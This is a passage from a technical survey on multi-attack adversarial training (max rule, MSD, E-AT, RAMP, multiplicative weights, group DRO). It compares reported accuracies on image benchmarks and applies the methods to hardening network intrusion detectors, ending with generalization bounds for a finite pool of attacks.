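Worst-case selection over separate attacks did not fully protect the max-rule models against combinations of those attacks. Mixtures such as a smaller rotation followed by a smaller $\ell_\infty$ change lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0% on CIFAR10.

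The worst result came from MNIST models trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together, which reached only about 50% union accuracy. Part of the cause was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop pointing toward damaging changes that still exist. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and the networks learned filters that ignored pixel values below a threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can push a pixel over the threshold, but the gradient is zero until it does, so PGD has no direction to follow. Gradient-free attacks did find the damaging changes.

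Masking can make the max rule select the wrong attack. If the $\ell_1$ search fails to find a damaging change, it returns a low loss, so the rule selects some other attack and the model isn't trained on the weakness that the $\ell_1$ search missed.

### Selecting at every step

Maini and colleagues thought that comparing finished attacks was part of the problem. Under the max rule, each attack runs separately within its own region, and the comparison comes at the end. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), makes the comparison throughout the search:

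1. Start from the unaltered image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Try one step suited to each norm, and move each result back into that norm's permitted region.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

After a fixed number of steps, the model trains on the final image. The search may begin with an $\ell_\infty$ step and finish with $\ell_1$ steps, a sequence that no attack would produce on its own. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

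| Dataset | Method | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Max rule | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST | Average rule | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR10 | Max rule | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR10 | Average rule | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR10 | MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

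Maini and colleagues concluded that the simple rules can produce unintended trade-offs. On MNIST, the average rule produced a model with 65.2% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ but 39.2% under $\ell_1$. On CIFAR10, the max rule did worse than the average rule on union accuracy, which it is supposed to improve.

An exact max rule could hardly have this problem so badly, which suggests that the problem comes from the attacks used in training. On MNIST, nearly all the models kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks alone, and most of the drop came from a gradient-free attack. To get reasonable results, Maini and colleagues had to enlarge the $\ell_1$ radius for the average rule and restart the $\ell_1$ attack more often for the max rule. Even so, only 10% of the settings they tried for the max rule gave a model with over 40% worst-case accuracy, while around 40% of the settings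 for MSD gave over 50%.

MSD works only with generators that take gradient steps from a shared starting point. It could merge several versions of PGD, but not stored examples or a GAN, which supply finished flows. A pool that included both kinds would still need the max rule to compare the finished flows with the result of the merged search.

### Cutting the cost

Madaan and colleagues also proposed stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which picks one attack type at random for each batch instead of running every generator on every example. It takes about as much compute as training on one attack, whatever the size of the pool. On average it weights the attacks equally, as the average rule does.

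Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, removed the $\ell_2$ attack from training instead. Their argument begins with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. If every point in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ regions lies on the correct side, so does every point on a line between them. At the usual CIFAR10 settings, these points include an $\ell_2$ region with a radius of about 0.6, more than the 0.5 that researchers normally test. A linear classifier that resists the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore resists the $\ell_2$ attack without training on it. Deep networks with ReLUs are linear in pieces, so Croce and Hein expected the result to hold approximately for them.

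Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), trains each batch on either an $\ell_1$ or an $\ell_\infty$ attack. For fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model, it chooses the $\ell_1$ attack with probability

$$\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_\infty},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_\infty$ are the model's recent error rates under the two attacks. A model with error rates of 92% under $\ell_1$ and 52% under $\ell_\infty$ would train on $\ell_1$ in 64% of its batches. Measuring these rates costs nothing extra, because the program takes them from batches it has already attacked.

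Croce and Hein trained the same CIFAR10 network with each method. The accuracies below are percentages from full training. The times come from a separate fine-tuning run, in which an epoch (one pass through the data) took 151 seconds with a single $\ell_\infty$ attack.

| Method | Unaltered | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.4 | 161 |
| Average rule | 84.6 | 40.1 | 479 |
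| Max rule | 80.4 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 42.4 | 160 |

In Croce and Hein's tests, the max rule matches MSD, after trailing it by 12 points in the earlier tests. They used a newer gradient attack, APGD, and a stronger test for $\ell_1$ changes, so the absolute scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The max rule probably caught up because it had better attacks to choose from. The average rule took three times as much computation as SAT and didn't improve union accuracy.

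Fine-tuning saved even more time. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of an $\ell_\infty$-trained model from 7.7% to 42.2%, about the same as full E-AT training.

The choice of rule also affected robustness to attacks that none of the methods had trained on. Croce and Hein tested a larger network against eight such attacks, including small patches and artificial fog. Union accuracy was 15.3% for the max rule, 15.9% for E-AT and 10.9% for the average rule, compared with 8.6% for the best model trained on one norm. All of these are low, but training on the worst cases appears to help somewhat against attacks outside the pool.

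Dropping an attack is safe only when training on the remaining attacks covers it. Croce and Hein recommended leaving out the $\ell_2$ attack only when its radius was small enough. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tested a case outside that condition by raising the $\ell_2$ radius from 0.5 to 1.5, well above the 0.6 that training on the extreme norms should cover. E-AT, which leaves out the $\ell_2$ attack, had a union accuracy of 25.5%, against 35.6% for the max rule. No comparable theorem exists for traffic generators, so a developer would have to rely on a cross-attack table to see which ones cover which.

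The time savings are much larger when the list of attacks is long. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned image classifiers on 21 attacks, including fog, blur and JPEG compression. The average rule took 47,241 seconds and random sampling took 2,387, about a twentieth as long. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack was almost identical, at 51.5% for the average rule and 51.4% for random sampling.

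Calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS) treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, learning which attacks are most useful to train on while training is under way. It is more likely to pick an attack if training on it has recently lowered the model's loss on that attack or on others. It also gives a bonus to rarely used attacks so that none disappears from training. CAS took 2,408 seconds and reached a weighted average of 51.8% over the attacks, a gain over random sampling no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The advantage was clearer on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at 57.8% against 55.9%. The comparison doesn't include the max rule, and weighted averages are weak evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who picks the best of the 21 attacks for each image.

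### When training on one attack undoes another

If one generator produces the highest loss on almost every flow, the model may lose its resistance to the others. In principle the max rule corrects this, because the losses under a rarely selected generator rise until they become the highest. The correction fails if that generator's search is too weak to find the attacks that now succeed, and even when it works, it may come only after many updates.

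Forgetting can be quick. Jiang and Singh took an $\ell_\infty$-trained model and fine-tuned it on $\ell_1$ attacks, and it lost a large part of its $\ell_\infty$ robustness within one epoch. E-AT, which alternates between the two, also lost a good deal. Their remedy is RAMP, which first chooses the two attacks whose permitted regions have the largest volumes. At the standard CIFAR10 settings these are $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$. It then trains on

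$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

$L_{\max}$ is the max rule's loss over the two attacks. $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities differ between the two attacks. This term includes only examples that the model classifies correctly under the attack it already resists, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In the traffic case, a detector might give a malicious flow a score of 0.9 after padding and 0.4 after a delay. The divergence is

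$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.4}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.55.$$

It falls to zero if the score after the delay rises to 0.9, but also if both scores fall to 0.4, so the training still needs $L_{\max}$ to penalise the missed detections.

After one epoch of fine-tuning, RAMP had preserved 14% more union robustness than E-AT and 28% more than training on $\ell_1$ alone. Its lead over the max rule is much smaller. In full CIFAR10 training it reached 44.6% union accuracy against 44.0%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The lead was wider at the larger $\ell_2$ radius, at 37.1% against 35.6%, but when Jiang and Singh fine-tuned already trained models at that radius, RAMP scored 36.9% and the max rule 36.6%. RAMP takes less computation than the max rule over all three norms, which may be the better reason to use it.

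The winner can also alternate. An update against padding makes the detector more vulnerable to delays, the next update against delays weakens it against padding, and training goes back and forth. Wang and colleagues analyse a closely related case, in which a model trains on one attack and then on another. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average risk over both attacks, $\psi$ the angle between $g$ and the gradient of the second attack's risk, and $\Delta\theta$ the change in the model's parameters. They bound the change in average risk by approximately

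$$-\|g\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the risk curves. The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the second is the cost of moving too far. Average risk does not rise as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\|g\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

With $\|g\|=0.5$, $\lambda_{\max}=10$ and $\cos\psi=0.8$, the parameters can move by up to 0.08. If the attacks conflict more, so that $\cos\psi=0.2$, the limit drops to 0.02.

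The bound suggests smaller updates and frequent switching, so that no single attack moves the model far. Per-example selection already mixes attacks within a batch whenever the strongest attack differs between flows. Another option is PCGrad, which computes a gradient for every attack and projects out the conflicting parts. In the test on 21 attacks, it had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10, 52.1%, but took as long as the average rule. A developer can also replace the selection of a single attack with learned weights over the generators, since the weights change more gradually.

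### The price in clean accuracy

Training on the worst version of every input tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the max rule had the best union accuracy but the lowest clean accuracy, four points below the average rule. Jiang and Singh attribute this to distribution shift: the max rule selects images that differ more from ordinary ones, so the model adapts to data that rarely occurs outside an attack. For a NIDS, this could mean more false alarms on benign traffic.

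The simplest remedy is to keep unaltered, or clean, examples in the loss. CAS gives them a weight of one ninth. RAMP uses a more selective method called gradient projection. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the model on clean images and another on attacked images, then compares the two parameter updates layer by layer. If the updates for a layer point in broadly the same direction, RAMP scales the clean update by the cosine of the angle between them and mixes it into the attack update. If they conflict, it discards the clean update for that layer.

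The ordinary training adds little computation, since an epoch took 6 seconds, compared with 78 for an epoch of adversarial training on one attack. With $\lambda=2$, RAMP matched the max rule's 44.0% union accuracy and raised clean accuracy from 80.4% to 82.1%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The CIFAR10 scores from 2019 to 2021 are mostly out of date. By 2024, Jiang and Singh had reached 53.3% union accuracy by fine-tuning a much larger network trained with extra data. E-AT reached 51.6% on the same network, so most of the improvement over the earlier 42 to 44% came from the network and the data, and a smaller part from the training rule.

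Recent methods mostly add to worst-case training. *S2O* (2026) combines RAMP with a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, and claims the best union accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 for two of the non-standard sets of radii that Jiang and Singh used. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) changes the network to a mixture of experts, in which a router decides how much each of several subnetworks contributes to the answer for each input. Its union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, against 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, against 35.8%. Specialised subnetworks may reduce the conflict between attacks, but on CIFAR-100 the network still misclassified more than four in five images under at least one of the three norms.

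Papers define union robustness differently. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks. A model with accuracies of 50% and 60% would score 55% by that definition, though it can classify at most 50% of images correctly under both types of attack.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives the most direct recent comparison of the selection rules. It pairs $\ell_\infty$ attacks with StAdv, an attack that slightly bends an image. Union accuracy on the two attacks was 40.8% for the max rule, 39.0% for random sampling and 28.0% for the average rule. Random sampling took half as long as either of the others and had slightly higher clean accuracy than the max rule (83.2% versus 82.6%). The average rule had the highest clean accuracy, 86.4%, but was much less robust to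 $\ell_\infty$ attacks (30.1%) than to StAdv (54.4%).

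## Weighting the generators instead of selecting one

The max rule lets the adversary pick a different generator for every flow. A second form of worst-case training restricts the adversary to one set of probabilities over the generators for the whole dataset. The model trains on a mixture of attacks weighted by these probabilities, and a generator's weight rises while the model performs poorly against it.

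### The weighted objective

Write $R_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,G_k(x),y)]$ for the expected loss when generator $k$ alters every flow. The weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are at least zero and add up to 1, and the set of all such weights is the simplex $\Delta_K$. The developer solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w\in\Delta_K}\;\sum_{k=1}^K w_k R_k(\theta).$$

For any model $\theta$,

$$\max_{w\in\Delta_K}\sum_k w_kR_k(\theta)=\max_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,G_k(x),y)\big]$$

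$$\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k L(\theta,G_k(x),y)\big].$$

The first line holds because a weighted mean can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. The second line is the earlier inequality between whole-dataset and per-example selection. Both relations hold for every model, so they also hold after minimising over models.

The last expression is the pool risk, so the weighted objective is never higher than the pool risk and may be much lower. In the earlier four-flow example, the weighted objective is 0.90, compared with 1.625 for per-example selection. The pool risk can therefore be high even when the weighted loss is low.

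### A game between the defender and the pool

The weighted objective describes a zero-sum game. The defender picks a model $\theta$, the adversary picks a generator $k$, and the defender's loss $R_k(\theta)$ is the adversary's gain. The game is finite because the pool has $K$ members and a computer can represent only a finite, though enormous, number of models.

Suppose detector A has an expected loss of 0.1 against padding and 0.9 against delays, and detector B has the reverse. If the defender commits to either detector, the adversary picks the generator with the higher loss, and the expected loss is 0.9. If the defender instead chooses a detector for each flow by tossing a fair coin, the expected loss is 0.5 against both generators. The adversary can also guarantee an expected loss of 0.5 by weighting the generators equally, so neither side can do better.

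John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) says that every finite zero-sum game has such a value. With $P$ for a probability distribution over models,

$$\min_P\max_w\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\sum_k w_kR_k(\theta)\;=\;\max_w\min_\theta\sum_k w_kR_k(\theta).$$

On the right-hand side, the defender can use a single model, because a defender who already knows the weights gains nothing by randomising. The theorem doesn't imply that one model can reach the value when the adversary moves second. In the example, the value is 0.5, but the best single detector has a worst-case loss of 0.9.

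When the losses are convex in the parameters, the defender can average the parameters of several models and do at least as well as by randomising over them. Neural network losses are not convex, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) proved that finding a single near-optimal solution is NP-hard in general, even with a procedure that solves the problem exactly for any fixed weighting of the losses.

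Finding the right weights may not help either. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two data points and a one-parameter model. The best parameter value has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a value with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Averaging predictions avoids this difficulty because cross-entropy is convex in the prediction. If two detectors give a malicious flow scores of 0.9 and 0.4, their losses average 0.51, while their average score of 0.65 has a loss of 0.43. An ensemble that averages its members' scores is therefore at least as good as picking a member at random. Chen and colleagues note that this ensemble is itself a neural network with one extra layer, but the defender has to run every member on every flow.

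### Multiplicative weights

A standard way to find the adversary's weights is to multiply each one by a factor that grows with the loss:

$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\,e^{\eta R_k(\theta)}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta R_j(\theta)}}.$$

If three generators have equal weights, losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, the factors are $e^{0.9}\approx2.46$, $e^{0.6}\approx1.82$ and $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$. Dividing each by their sum, 5.63, gives weights of about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. If the losses never changed, the first weight would reach 0.54 after two steps and 0.95 after ten. In practice, the model trains most on the first generator, its loss falls, and weight shifts to the other generators.

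Chen and colleagues use this update in a procedure with $T$ rounds. Each round trains a model on the current mixture of losses, measures that model's loss under every generator, and updates the generators' weights. After the last round, the defender keeps all $T$ models and draws one at random for each input.

Let $\tau$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any single model can achieve. If all losses lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$, then

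$$\max_k\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T R_k(\theta_t)\;\le\;\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{T}}.$$

The square root bounds the adversary's regret, which is how much more it could have gained per round by using the best fixed generator throughout. The number $\alpha$ measures the quality of the defender's optimiser, which must return, for every set of weights, a model whose weighted loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible.

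The proof starts from the regret bound, which implies that the average loss under the worst generator exceeds the average weighted loss by at most the square-root term. The assumption about the optimiser limits the weighted loss in each round to $\alpha$ times the minimum for that round's weights. That minimum is at most $\tau$, because the model with the lowest worst-case loss has a loss of at most $\tau$ under every generator and therefore under any mixture of them.

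The regret term grows slowly with the size of the pool because it depends on $\ln K$. With 50 rounds, it is 0.25 for five generators and 0.40 for fifty. But reducing it to 0.05 for five generators takes 1,288 rounds, each with its own trained model. Chen and colleagues also prove a version in which the added term falls in proportion to $1/T$, but $\alpha\tau$ is multiplied by $1+\eta$.

The weak point is the assumption about the optimiser. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neural network training is not guaranteed to satisfy it, but they assume that stochastic gradient descent does. If it finds a poor solution for some mixtures, $\alpha$ may be large and the bound of little use. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a developer would have to cap and rescale it. The bound further assumes that each $R_k$ is the same function in every round. This is true for stored examples and frozen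 generators, but not for a generator that trains alongside the detector.

The same dependence on an optimiser appears when the roles are reversed. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, give the defender a finite list of $n$ classifiers and let the attacker choose any small change to the input. Multiplicative weights come within $\delta$ of the game's value in about $(\ln n)/\delta^2$ rounds, a result they credit to Freund and Schapire. This guarantee requires the attacker to find the best change against any weighting of the classifiers, which they show is NP-hard when there are many classifiers, even if all are linear.

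Chen and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with corrupted images rather than attacks. They used four sets of corruptions (background, shrink, pixel and mixed), with four corruptions in each set, and networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They compared learning the weights with training on a single corruption, alternating between corruptions, and keeping the weights equal. Learning the weights gave a lower worst-case loss than all three, and the differences were statistically significant over ten runs. Each additional round tended to help less, largely because the weights had settled.

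With 50 rounds, the worst-case loss was 1.25 to 1.31 for a network drawn at random and 0.19 to 0.34 for the ensemble of all 50 networks, depending on the corruption set. The ensemble's lower loss comes from averaging predictions, which would probably also help an ensemble trained with equal weights. The comparison with equal weights is therefore better evidence for the weighting itself.

### A pull towards equal weights

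Without any restriction, the maximum over the simplex puts all the weight on one generator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, the 2021 version of their 2019 framework for pools of attacks, argue that this makes training unstable. They subtract a penalty for moving away from equal weights:

$$\min_\theta\max_{w\in\Delta_K}\;\sum_k w_kR_k(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_k\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2.$$

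With $\gamma=0$ this is the original objective, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the average rule. The weight update is a projected gradient step,

$$w_k\leftarrow\Big[w_k+\beta\Big(R_k(\theta)-\gamma\big(w_k-\tfrac1K\big)\Big)-\mu\Big]_+.$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. The value $\mu$ is the same for every generator and makes the new weights add up to 1. Unlike a multiplicative step, this one can reduce a weight to exactly zero.

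If the losses in the three-generator example stay at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights settle at 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23 with $\gamma=3$, and at 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03 with $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma$ is 0.3 or below, the first generator gets all the weight.

For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues put the maximum over weights inside the expectation, so each image has its own weights. With $\gamma=0$, this is the max rule. Their training experiments are therefore better evidence for softening per-example selection than for using one set of weights across a dataset.

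They trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks of the same sizes that Maini and colleagues used. Training alternated model updates with several steps that updated the attacks and their weights together, and it took 1.15 times as long as training with the max or average rule. The table gives union accuracy in percent. AutoAttack is a stronger set of attacks that needs little tuning.

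| Dataset | Test | Max rule | Average rule | MSD | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original attacks | 42.1 | 34.9 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| MNIST | AutoAttack | 36.9 | 30.5 | 55.9 | 59.3 |
| CIFAR10 | Original attacks | 34.9 | 40.6 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR10 | AutoAttack | 30.8 | 40.4 | 44.1 | 46.2 |

Learned weights beat MSD by 2 to 6 points. They beat the max rule by much more, but the max rule did far better in Croce and Hein's later tests, so these figures probably overstate that lead. Wang and colleagues credit the gain to weights that shift quickly towards the harder attacks, reducing the imbalance between attacks. The final MNIST results don't fully support this explanation. Accuracy under the three attacks ranges from 67.2% to 76.1% with learned weights and from 62.7% to 67.9% with MSD, so the model with learned weights is more accurate under each attack, but its accuracy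 varies more between attacks.

The gains were smaller in the 2019 version, where Wang and colleagues trained small MNIST networks on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.0, replacing the average rule with learned weights raised worst-case accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% on one network and from 84.3% to 84.8% on another. At a radius of 0.5, training on $\ell_\infty$ alone did better than learned weights, with 77.2% against 75.6% on the first network. The $\ell_2$ attack was redundant at this radius because 99.98% of $\ell_2$ attacks already fell within the $\ell_\infty$ region. Learning the weights doesn't remove the need to drop redundant attacks from the pool.

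A developer can at least use the weights to see which attack is hardest to defend against. The weight on the $\ell_2$ attack grew with the $\ell_2$ radius, and from a radius of about 2.5 that attack dominated training.

Reusing the final weights in a new run may not work as well as learning them again. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues searched for altered MNIST images that fool four classifiers at once. The search succeeded 48.2% of the time with equal weights on the classifiers, 90.2% with learned weights, and 77.8% with weights fixed at the average of their final values in earlier searches. The experiment tested an attack rather than a defence, but it suggests that part of the benefit comes from changing the weights during the search.

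### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the same weighted objective but weights groups of ordinary data instead of generators. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to models that rely on misleading cues. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a classifier can score well on average by using the background and still fail on this group.

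Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm takes an example from one group, raises that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, and scales the model's gradient step by the new weight. They found an earlier algorithm, which trained on the worst group at each iteration, unstable in some settings. Their own takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, they prove a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations but grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Chen and colleagues' bound grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but their method measures every loss in every round.

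The main experimental finding was that weighting often fails when the network can fit its training data perfectly. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the worst group. In CelebA, the model sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted every example.

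| Dataset | Ordinary training, to convergence | Group DRO, to convergence | Ordinary training, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When trained to convergence, the group DRO models classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, so they were overfitting that group. Once the loss is near zero on every group, the group weights have little effect on training. Early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters both keep the losses high enough for the weights to matter. The penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. With either kind of regularisation, ordinary training still sacrificed accuracy on the small groups to keep its average high.

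A detector trained on a weighted pool could overfit in the same way. The risk is probably greatest with fixed changes and stored examples, because a large network can memorise a finite set of altered flows. A developer should therefore measure the loss under each generator on flows the model hasn't trained on.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. This gives small groups more weight because they are easier to overfit. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The correction would have no effect if every generator in the pool altered the same flows, since all the groups would be the same size. It could help if some generators handle only a rare category of attack, as IDSGAN's do.

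### When to weight and when to select

Weighting has an advantage when the losses are noisy. Suppose five generators are equally damaging to a flow, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes each measured loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the five measurements will average about 0.35 above the true loss, and the max rule will run all five generators only to pick one in effect at random. Averaging each generator's loss over 1,000 flows cuts the standard deviation to about 0.01, so the weights respond mainly to real differences between generators.

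The second advantage is that training takes less computation. With learned weights, the program can draw one generator per flow, with probability $w_k$, and train on its output. For five ten-step attacks, this takes as much computation as about 33 forward passes per flow, compared with 158 for the max rule. The losses on the sampled flows can also update the weights, provided the program corrects for how often it runs each generator. Croce and Hein's E-AT does something similar with its two attacks.

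Selection works better than weighting when a generator causes a high loss on a few flows and a low loss on the rest. Suppose generator A causes a loss of 0.4 on all 1,000 malicious flows in a dataset, which isn't enough for any of them to evade detection. Generator B causes a loss of 0.1 on 980 flows and 4.0 on the other 20, all of which evade detection. The average loss is 0.40 for A and 0.18 for B. If the weights start equal, the learning rate is 1 and the losses stay the same, B's weight falls to about 1% after 20 steps. It starts to rise again only after training has brought A's average loss below 0.18. The max rule trains on B's versions of those 20 flows starting with the first pass.

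If the 20 flows have something in common, the developer can give them their own weight. Suppose they are the only data-theft flows in the dataset. Splitting each generator's output into theft and other traffic produces four groups, and B's theft flows have an average loss of 4.0. A single multiplicative step raises that group's weight from 0.25 to 0.93. However, the developer has to know which categories to separate. A group of 20 flows is also even smaller than the 56 waterbirds on land, so the detector may memorise the flows instead of learning to resist B.

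## What a finite pool guarantees and where the guarantee stops

A developer who trains on a pool can measure how often the pool's own generators beat the detector, but an attacker can use anything in the allowed set, so this measurement may miss part of the risk. Learning theory has many results about the risk the developer can measure, and far fewer about the rest.

### Pool risk, true robust risk and the coverage gap

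For a model $\theta$, the pool risk and the true robust risk are

$$R_{\text{pool}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k\le K}L(\theta,G_k(x),y)\Big],\qquad R_{\text{true}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The coverage gap is the difference between them:

$$\text{Gap}(\theta)=R_{\text{true}}(\theta)-R_{\text{pool}}(\theta).$$

If every generator output lies in the allowed set, the gap can't be negative, because the attacker's maximum is taken over a set that includes all the pool's outputs. The pool risk is then a lower bound on the true robust risk. In the stolen-file example, the pool's most damaging version had a loss of 1.20, while splitting the transfer across several connections gave 2.30. If nothing in the allowed set gives a higher loss than splitting, the gap on that flow is 1.10.

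Pool risk is a lower bound on true robust risk, so it can show that a detector is bad but not that it is good. A pool risk of 0.8 means a true robust risk of at least 0.8. If no model of a given design can bring the pool risk below 0.3, none can bring the true robust risk below 0.3. But a pool risk of 0.05 doesn't show how well the detector does against attacks outside the pool.

The bound fails when a generator produces impossible inputs. Suppose one generator returns a record with fewer bytes than the stolen files contain, and the detector's loss on it is 3.0. The pool's maximum on this flow is now 3.0 and the attacker's is still 2.30, so the gap is −0.70. Averaging the gaps across flows can then hide a real weakness. If a second flow has a gap of +1.10, the average is 0.20, although the detector is still just as exposed on the second flow. The max rule also trains on the impossible record,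 because it has the highest loss. The rest of this section assumes that every output is valid, which takes some work to ensure for network traffic.

Write $\hat R_{\text{pool}}$ for the average worst loss over the training flows. Then

$$R_{\text{true}}(\theta)=\hat R_{\text{pool}}(\theta)+\big[R_{\text{pool}}(\theta)-\hat R_{\text{pool}}(\theta)\big]+\text{Gap}(\theta).$$

Training reduces the first term. The bracketed term is the sampling error, the difference between performance on the training flows and on new flows under the same generators. More data from those generators shrinks the sampling error but not the coverage gap. Training can widen that gap by making the model worse on versions that the pool doesn't produce.

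### How much data a fixed list of changes requires

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, studied the sampling error for a fixed list of alterations. The learner gets unaltered training examples and knows the possible alterations of each. At test time, an adversary replaces each input with one of its $K$ altered versions. This is another zero-sum game, but the adversary chooses separately for each input, so the relevant loss is the pool risk.

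Their algorithm needs a regret-minimising procedure, such as multiplicative weights, applied to the altered versions, and a procedure that returns the model with the lowest error on any weighted set of examples. After enough rounds, the two sides' choices are close to optimal on the training sample.

What remains is to show that good results on the sample carry over to new inputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable difference between the two, $\delta$ the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and $|H|$ the number of models the learner can choose from. Feige and colleagues' bound on the number of examples is

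$$O\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{|H|}{\delta}\Big).$$

This requires a finite set of models. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, kept the same game and extended the analysis to infinite sets. They measured the richness of a set of models by its VC dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. Detectors that flag any flow longer than some cutoff have $V=1$. They can give a single flow either label, but no cutoff flags the shorter of two flows and passes the longer one. The journal version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), gives the sample size for two labels as

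$$O\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(KV\log^{3/2+\alpha}(KV)+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this requirement by 4, compared with 16 under the older bound. The price is that the requirement now grows slightly faster than in proportion to the size of the pool.

The proof treats the pool loss as a maximum of $K$ ordinary losses, one per generator. Attias and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of such maxima. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. If a set of loss functions can't match random labels, a low average loss on a large sample is unlikely to be due to chance.

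A simpler count shows why a finite list helps. Take $m$ training flows and run all $K$ generators on each, which gives $Km$ altered flows. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, models with VC dimension $V$ can label these in at most $(eKm/V)^V$ ways when $Km$ is at least $V$. The labels determine which of the $m$ original flows evade detection under at least one generator, so the number of possible evasion patterns is no larger. For the models to produce every pattern of evasion on the $m$ flows, they would need $2^m$ patterns, which requires

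$$m\le V\log_2\frac{eKm}{V}.$$

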